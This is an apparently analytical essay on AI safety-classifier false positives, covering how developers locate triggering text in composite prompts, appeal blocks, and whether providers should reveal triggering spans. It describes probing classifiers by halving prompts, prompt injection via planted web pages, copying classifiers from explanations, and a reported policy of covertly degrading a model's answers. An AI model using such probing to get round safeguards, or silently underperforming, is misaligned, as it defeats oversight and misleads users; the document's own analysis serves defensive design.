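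Bedrock also lets developers tag the parts of a prompt they want its filter to screen. The filter ignores the rest, as AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* explains, but the main model still receives the full prompt. A developer can therefore run the inclusion test by tagging one source at a time, without changing what the main model reads. If the filter scores all tagged parts together, the developer can also run a leave-one-out test by tagging every source except one.

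Tags can prevent false positives as well as locate them. A system prompt tells the model what to be and how to behave, and so do many prompt attacks. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives the example of a bank's system prompt that begins by telling the model it is a banking assistant. A filter can confuse this with a user's attempt to turn the assistant into a chemistry expert, so AWS tells developers to tag the user's input, which makes the filter skip the system prompt. On the two interfaces that use these tags, the prompt-attack filter doesn't run without them.

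AWS suggests leaving search results from trusted sources, and earlier turns that the guardrail may already have screened, out of the guardrail's checks. This saves money and avoids blocks, but the sources must actually be trustworthy. Anyone can write a web page, so an agent that searches the open web shouldn't exempt its search results. The developer also may not be the one who finally decides what gets checked. For guardrails that an organisation enforces, AWS's *SelectiveContentGuarding* lists a selective and a comprehensive mode, with separate settings for system prompts and messages.

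Screening sources separately, like scoring windows separately, misses triggers and real violations that exist only in combination. In case 2 of the newsletter example, the tool descriptions and the flu report would both pass. If a classifier that reads the whole prompt has blocked it, the developer still won't know why.

The opposite error happens when a source looks suspicious only because it is screened without its context. For example, a leaflet on spraying for mosquitoes may look suspicious by itself but ordinary next to a request for a public-health newsletter. Screening both the whole prompt and each source helps to distinguish these errors. If only the whole prompt fails, the developer should test combinations of sources. If one source fails but the whole prompt passes, other text is diluting that source or making it look harmless.

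### Contesting a block

A developer who thinks a block is a mistake can report it, but will rarely get an explanation. In Anthropic's apps, users can choose "Send feedback", and Anthropic says that reports of wrongly blocked requests help it narrow the safeguards. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the command is "/feedback" (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*). ChatGPT has a thumbs-down button for some responses, but OpenAI cautions that using it won't immediately remove checks on an account. For repeated blocks of clearly harmless requests, OpenAI asks users to contact support with the exact safety message and the model they were using. It also helps to include a minimal sufficient set, meaning parts of the prompt that together still trigger the block, with nothing left that could be removed without lifting it.

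Xinyu He (2026) reported in April that a GPT-5.4 deployment on Microsoft's Azure had begun refusing even "hi", with no change to the code or system prompt. A moderator's reply six days later began with instructions for finding the request's correlation ID, which support staff can use to look up the request. Xinyu He couldn't tell whether a content filter was responsible.

Formal appeals seem to concern account warnings and restrictions more than single prompts. In the OpenAI forum thread *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, one user reported that an appeal through the website form had failed and that support treated the result as final. A reply called clearer information about triggers "useful feedback" but gave no timeline. Another user, in *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, had recently built a web page editor and couldn't tell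 from the warning which activity had caused it. Both accounts are one-sided and may be incomplete, but they describe the same lack of detail found in the API errors.

Another option is a verified-access program, which loosens the safeguards for approved users. Anthropic has one for cybersecurity, which doesn't currently include Opus 5.5, and one for life-sciences organisations. The life-sciences program is for internal research and development, so a county health department that only writes newsletters might not qualify.

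OpenAI's cybersecurity program, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak, and OpenAI also accepts some applications from biology researchers at approved organisations. Applicants for cybersecurity access may have to describe their organisation, their defensive work and the workspace they plan to use. OpenAI doesn't approve everyone, and it limits access to internal users and workflows, which rules out an agent that serves customers. Even after approval, OpenAI applies the standard safeguards to GPT-6.1 Terra requests that don't include the program's setting, so an approved developer who still gets blocked should check that setting before searching the prompt for a trigger.

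Perspective offers the most precise way to submit corrections. Developers can suggest training data by sending Google the score they think a comment, or any span within it, should have received. This option will end when the service closes.

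## Whether it is safe to show developers the triggering span

In June 2026, Anthropic changed its policy on how much to tell users when a safeguard affects their request. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, the model's blocks for biology and cybersecurity were visible, but its safeguards against frontier-model development, such as building the software that trains large models, were hidden. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the original policy, under which Fable 5 would keep answering such requests but Anthropic would make the answers less effective without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), but critics called it "secret sabotage".

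Within two days, Anthropic announced that it would make these safeguards visible. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, which had let Anthropic launch quickly with very few false positives. The company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. In the full statement, which frb1 copied in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic also warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives while it improved the classifiers. Under the revised policy in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the API blocks a flagged request and returns a reason with a category.

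The warning suggests that disclosure can lead a provider to block developers with harmless prompts more often. If the provider expects a disclosure to help people get around a classifier, it can compensate by blocking more borderline prompts, including harmless ones. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. It may have been small or brief, because by September the company was reporting few false positives in this category.

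The reversal was about revealing that a safeguard had acted at all. While the safeguard was hidden, developers had no verdict to investigate, so they couldn't start any of the tests for locating a trigger. Showing developers the trigger's location would reveal more than a verdict does, so Anthropic's worry about probing also applies to showing the location.

### What developers would gain

The most obvious benefit is that developers can fix the prompt faster, but how much faster depends on the prompt. If one of 40 segments triggers the block, halving finds it in about six requests, so getting the location from the provider would save little work. It would save much more when several segments are responsible, because halving can then fail and a full search may need hundreds of tests. It would also help developers who have never heard of halving, who are probably the majority.

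Showing developers the triggering span speeds up repair only if removing that span lifts the block. In case 1 of the flu newsletter example, the tool descriptions and the flu report can each trigger the classifier, so a developer who was shown only the flu report would remove it and be blocked again. The provider should therefore remove the span and rerun its classifier before returning the location.

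Showing developers the triggering span could also improve their error reports. Participants in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), a study of moderation on online platforms, wanted more transparency, and the study concludes that a lack of it limits the feedback that experts and the public can give. Anthropic says that reports of mistaken blocks help it tune its classifiers. The provider has the classifier and usually the prompt, so it can find the trigger itself, but the developer can add context, for example that a list of flu strains came from a public bulletin. Developers can only do this if they know that the list triggered the classifier.

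The argument for telling developers what triggered the classifier is stronger when an attacker planted the text. Suppose the newsletter agent retrieves a web page with hidden instructions and a classifier blocks the prompt. The developer is the target of the attack, and if they don't know which page was responsible, the agent may retrieve it again. The attacker doesn't see the response to the developer's request, although they could open an account and test the page themselves. The developer needs only the page's name to exclude it, not the exact words that triggered the classifier.

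Finally, showing developers which text triggered the classifier could make providers more accountable. Ready, who trains small models for a travel app, objected that he couldn't tell whether a bad answer from Fable 5 came from a confused model or a hidden policy. A visible block would settle that, but he still wouldn't know whether the classifier reacted to something dangerous or to ordinary vocabulary. With enough triggering spans, outsiders could check whether a biology classifier keeps flagging the names of public-health databases, as Famulare suspected. There is a precedent in lending, where US law entitles people to a specific explanation when a lender turns them down (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025, *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*).

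Accurate highlights matter even more for holding the provider accountable than for fixing prompts. If the provider highlights suspicious-looking words that had little effect on the verdict, a developer will find out when they delete the words and get blocked again. A journalist or regulator who only reads a collection of highlights won't find out, so a bad classifier will look sensible to them.

### Whether explanations change what people do

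Providers also benefit from explanations if they teach people to follow the rules. Most of the evidence comes from Reddit, where moderators sometimes explain why they removed a post. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert linked explanations in a sample of 32 million posts to users' later behavior, according to an abstract in the forum thread *Transparency in moderation really matters*. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) summarizes earlier research as showing that removal explanations make later violations less likely. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), a survey of 907 Reddit users, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues found that people who received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again.

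More recent work mostly agrees. Alsup (2026), in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*, describes Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu's study of about 10,000 users in 40 Reddit communities. Users broke fewer rules after a removal, and the effect was stronger when they received an explanation or guidelines. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, found that users who saw explanations of other people's removals went on to post more. But *Who, Why, and How*, an analysis of 11.8 million moderation events, found that users' later behaviour depended on who moderated the post, the violation and the wording of the message.

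This evidence is only loosely relevant to developers. Apart from the survey, the studies observed what happened on Reddit instead of assigning explanations at random, and moderators may be more willing to explain themselves to users who seem well-meaning. The explanations also told people which rule they had broken, not which words had triggered a classifier. A forum user who breaks a rule can learn from that, but a developer with a false positive has broken no rule and may not have written the text. A highlighted span would mainly show them which harmless words to avoid.

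### What a location tells a prober

A prober is someone who sends requests to find out where a classifier draws the line. We can measure what a prober learns from each response in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A verdict gives at most one bit, and a location chosen from *m* possibilities adds at most log₂ *m* bits.

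| What the provider names | Possibilities | Most it can add to the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The source | 8 | 3 bits |
| The segment | 40 | 5.3 bits |
| The exact span, in a prompt of 20,000 tokens | About 200 million | 27.6 bits |

These are upper limits, and a location that the recipient could have guessed adds much less. A prober who puts a harmful request into a prompt already knows where it is, so they learn almost nothing from a response that names the source. The developer of a harmless agent learns a lot from the same response, because they often have no idea which source is responsible. This difference shrinks as the span gets shorter, because the prober doesn't know in advance exactly which words the classifier reacts to either.

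It is hard to say how much harm showing developers the triggering span would do. In *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (2024), participants worried that people would manipulate their text to get around proactive moderation tools, but the study didn't measure how often this happens.

### Copying the classifier

Explanations might also help someone build a copy of the classifier. That person could then test prompts on the copy, where the provider can't see or limit the tests.

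*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studies explanations that are gradients. If a model computes a weighted sum of its inputs, *f(x)* = *w · x*, its gradient is *w*, so a single explanation reveals every weight. For a network with *d* inputs and one hidden layer of *h* units, the paper proves that roughly *h* log *h* gradients are enough to reconstruct the network under certain assumptions. With predictions alone, the number of queries has to grow at least in proportion to *d* × *h*.

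They also trained copies of image classifiers. For a small network that recognised handwritten digits, training a copy to 95% accuracy took 10 gradients, compared with 1,000 queries without gradients. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Smoothing the gradients before releasing them made almost no difference.

A triggering span contains far less information than a gradient. For a prompt of 20,000 tokens, each represented by 4,096 numbers, the gradient consists of about 82 million numbers, while a span needs only a start and an end. The results are a good reason not to return raw gradients, and perhaps not precise scores for every token, but they provide little evidence about whether highlighting a paragraph is safe.

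*CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations closer to a highlight, using an earlier attack that copies classifiers for tables of data and chooses its next queries from SHAP and LIME explanations. Across six datasets and five kinds of model, choosing features by the explanation's ranking gave no systematic advantage over choosing them at random. LIME's explanations also include the cut-off values it uses to divide numbers into ranges. Using these cut-offs raised the copy's agreement with the original by up to 41 percentage points, but the attacker could calculate equally useful ones from their own data. For classifiers with continuous features, a new attack that used no explanations beat the earlier attack by 7 points, even when the earlier attack had LIME's full output.

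This suggests that telling people which parts of an input matter most may not do much to help them copy a model. But Magara and colleagues gave the attacker the classifier's probabilities, data similar to what the classifier was built for, and the type of model it was. An outsider who sees only verdicts starts with less information, so a ranking of the input's parts might help them more. The researchers also caution that their conclusions may not extend to neural networks.

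Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, 13 of them about copying models. They argue that the right measure is the difference the explanation makes to the same attacker:

*added leakage = success with predictions and explanations − success with predictions alone*

To measure how much an explanation helps an attacker, a study has to keep the attacker's other knowledge and number of queries the same. Many of the studies also changed the attack itself, so their results overstate or obscure what the explanation contributed. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe, and they found little research on text or language models. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a broader review, reports that explanations reduced the number of queries needed to copy a model.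 Providers therefore have reason to worry about copying, but the evidence doesn't show that returning a span would make it much easier.

### Text that the recipient isn't meant to see

A composite prompt contains text from several people, and the person who sees the error message may not be allowed to read all of it. Suppose the county health department lets residents ask its newsletter agent questions. If a resident asks about clinic hours and a classifier flags an internal note in the agent's memory, an error message that quotes the note shows the resident private information they didn't ask for.

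Oksuz and colleagues recommend distinguishing the caller, who sends the request, from the person whose data it contains and from the adversary. For most API requests, the caller is the developer's software. The developer can already read nearly everything in the prompt, so returning a span to them reveals little new text. Private text can leak if the software passes the span on to the user. It is safer for the software to show users a span only if it comes from text they supplied or can already open.

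Some text, such as the model's encrypted reasoning, is hidden even from the developer, and quoting a span of that reasoning would reveal what the encryption is meant to protect. In Claude Code, Anthropic is also the developer, and the user isn't necessarily meant to read the system prompt.

An error message can leak information even without quoting the triggering span. If it names the system prompt as the source, the user learns that the prompt contains something a biology classifier reacts to. Detailed scores can reveal more. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack in which someone used their own queries to learn how Shapley values relate to the inputs, then reconstructed another customer's data from that customer's Shapley values. The attack worked on tabular data, where each Shapley value describes a single feature. One score for a forty-page file couldn't reveal its wording, but a provider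 should be more careful with scores for single words in hidden text.

### Whether probers can find the location anyway

One reply to these objections, which has considerable merit, is that determined probers don't need the provider's help. Repeatedly halving the prompt finds a single trigger from the classifier's verdicts alone. Milli and colleagues showed that an attacker can estimate gradients from ordinary outputs, using roughly one extra query per input dimension. Oksuz and colleagues found that some attacks still work after a provider stops releasing explanations, because attackers can derive their own. For safety classifiers specifically, Anthropic's system card reports that testers found its cybersecurity safeguards extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break.

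However, the reply leaves out the work of finding the location. Every test uses up part of a rate limit, may cost money, and gives the provider another chance to notice a suspicious account. Hiding which of 40 segments was the trigger adds only about six requests, so the reply is convincing in that case. It is much weaker for exact words, especially when several triggers interact.

The reply also weakens the case for disclosure. If six requests are no obstacle to a prober, they shouldn't be much of an obstacle to a developer either. But a determined prober will script the tests, while most developers with a blocked newsletter will not. Disclosure mainly helps people who wouldn't make that effort, including most developers with a false positive but also casual probers. None of these studies measured how these groups compare in size, which is probably the most important unknown in the debate.

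### Naming only the source

A provider could name the source that contained the trigger, such as the flu report or a particular tool description, without saying where in that source it was. This would help developers whose prompts combine many sources, especially those whose agents have retrieved planted text. Naming one of eight sources reveals no wording and adds at most three bits of information. If the source is a long document, the developer can find the passage by repeatedly halving the text and testing each half. If two sources triggered the block together, the provider should name both.

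Microsoft's Prompt Shields already identifies the source of a prompt attack, but that doesn't show that doing so is equally safe for a biology classifier.

Zhong and colleagues argue more formally for less precise explanations. They study lending models made of simple rules, such as one that rejects anyone with an income below $5,000. Their method adds conditions to the explanation that are also true of the applicant, such as "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under". The longer explanation is still faithful under their definition, but it covers fewer people, so someone trying to copy the model learns less from it. They found that the method protected the model effectively in tests with three attack strategies and six ways of explaining decisions.

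Similarly, the provider can name the whole flu report instead of one phrase in it. Removing the report will usually lift the block if removing the phrase would, and someone probing the classifier doesn't learn which phrase mattered. The analogy is imperfect because a neural classifier has no explicit rules, so the provider still has to check that removing the report lifts the block.

### Showing spans only to verified developers

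Providers could show exact spans only to developers whose identity and work they have checked. Anthropic and OpenAI could extend their verified-access programs to include this. Security companies and biology laboratories would benefit most, because their ordinary work uses many of the terms that trigger classifiers.

Approved users already have looser safeguards, so they have fewer blocks that need explaining, and many developers of harmless agents may not qualify for approval. A separate, lighter check could serve those developers better. The provider would confirm their identity and show them the triggering spans without loosening the safeguards.

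Spans could still leak if someone stole or shared a verified account, or if the developer's software showed them to its users. Oksuz and colleagues list access control as a defence that earlier reviews propose, mainly to protect stored explanations. They cite no experiment showing how well it works, and they note that access control can't stop attackers from deriving explanations themselves.

### Limiting the number of locations

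A provider could return, say, ten locations a day to each account and only verdicts after that. Most developers need just a few. Even someone whose every session gets blocked may need only one, if the same server name is responsible each time. With 40 segments per prompt, ten locations would give someone probing the classifier at most 53 bits of information a day beyond what the verdicts reveal.

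The query limit has to reflect how much each response reveals. Ten gradients were enough to copy the digit classifier, so a limit of ten would not have prevented the copying. People can also spread their queries over several accounts. Oksuz and colleagues report that query limits can slow some attacks, but they class the evidence for these limits as partial or indirect.

Zhong and colleagues use a related safeguard: their method repeats an earlier explanation if it also fits a new query, instead of producing another. A provider could similarly keep naming the same file until the developer removes it, so that small changes to the prompt don't yield a series of slightly different spans. Adding random errors to the locations is less promising. Oksuz and colleagues describe one copying attack whose accuracy changed by at most 0.65 percentage points when the defender slightly altered the explanations.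 Even a small error could also point a developer to the wrong paragraph.

### Withholding locations for the gravest categories

Another option is to show developers the triggering span for most categories but withhold it for those where one successful evasion could do enormous harm, such as biological weapons. This would help developers blocked in the other categories without giving people who probe the classifiers any new information about the most important ones.

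The drawback is that false positives may be most common in those same categories, as Fable 5's launch settings for biology suggest. This policy would not have helped the flu newsletter. A provider could reduce the problem by withholding only the span in the grave categories and still naming its source.

Some screening services already return the positions of personal data but not of harmful content, probably because of how their filters work rather than the risk. Anthropic's original policy wasn't based on severity either, since the biology and cybersecurity blocks were the visible ones. There seems to be no published test of whether withholding positions by category makes a classifier harder to evade.

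### Running attribution during appeals

The provider could also withhold the triggering span's location until a developer appeals. The developer would submit the request's ID, and the provider would run an attribution method with full access to the classifier. A reviewer would then decide whether to name the span's source, show the span, or correct the classifier, which would help every developer with the same problem.

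Showing the span only after a person reviews an appeal leaks the least, because the reviewer can consider who is asking and whose text the span contains. It also adds little computation. Running leave-one-out on every block increases computation by 39%, but if developers appealed one block in 100, running it only on appeals would increase computation by about 0.4%.

The main drawback of appeals is delay. An agent that stops halfway through a task can't wait six days for a first reply, as Xinyu He did, so appeals suit recurring blocks better than isolated ones. The provider also has to store the prompt or ask the developer to send it again, and the reviewer may have to read users' private text. Some appeals will also be dishonest. Participants in *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* worried that users would submit feedback to manipulate a moderation model, so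 a provider shouldn't retrain its classifier on appeals without checking them.

One part of this system, an appeal form, already exists. Anthropic directed API users to it in its June statement, but didn't say whether it looks for the triggering span when reviewing an appeal or would tell the developer what it found.
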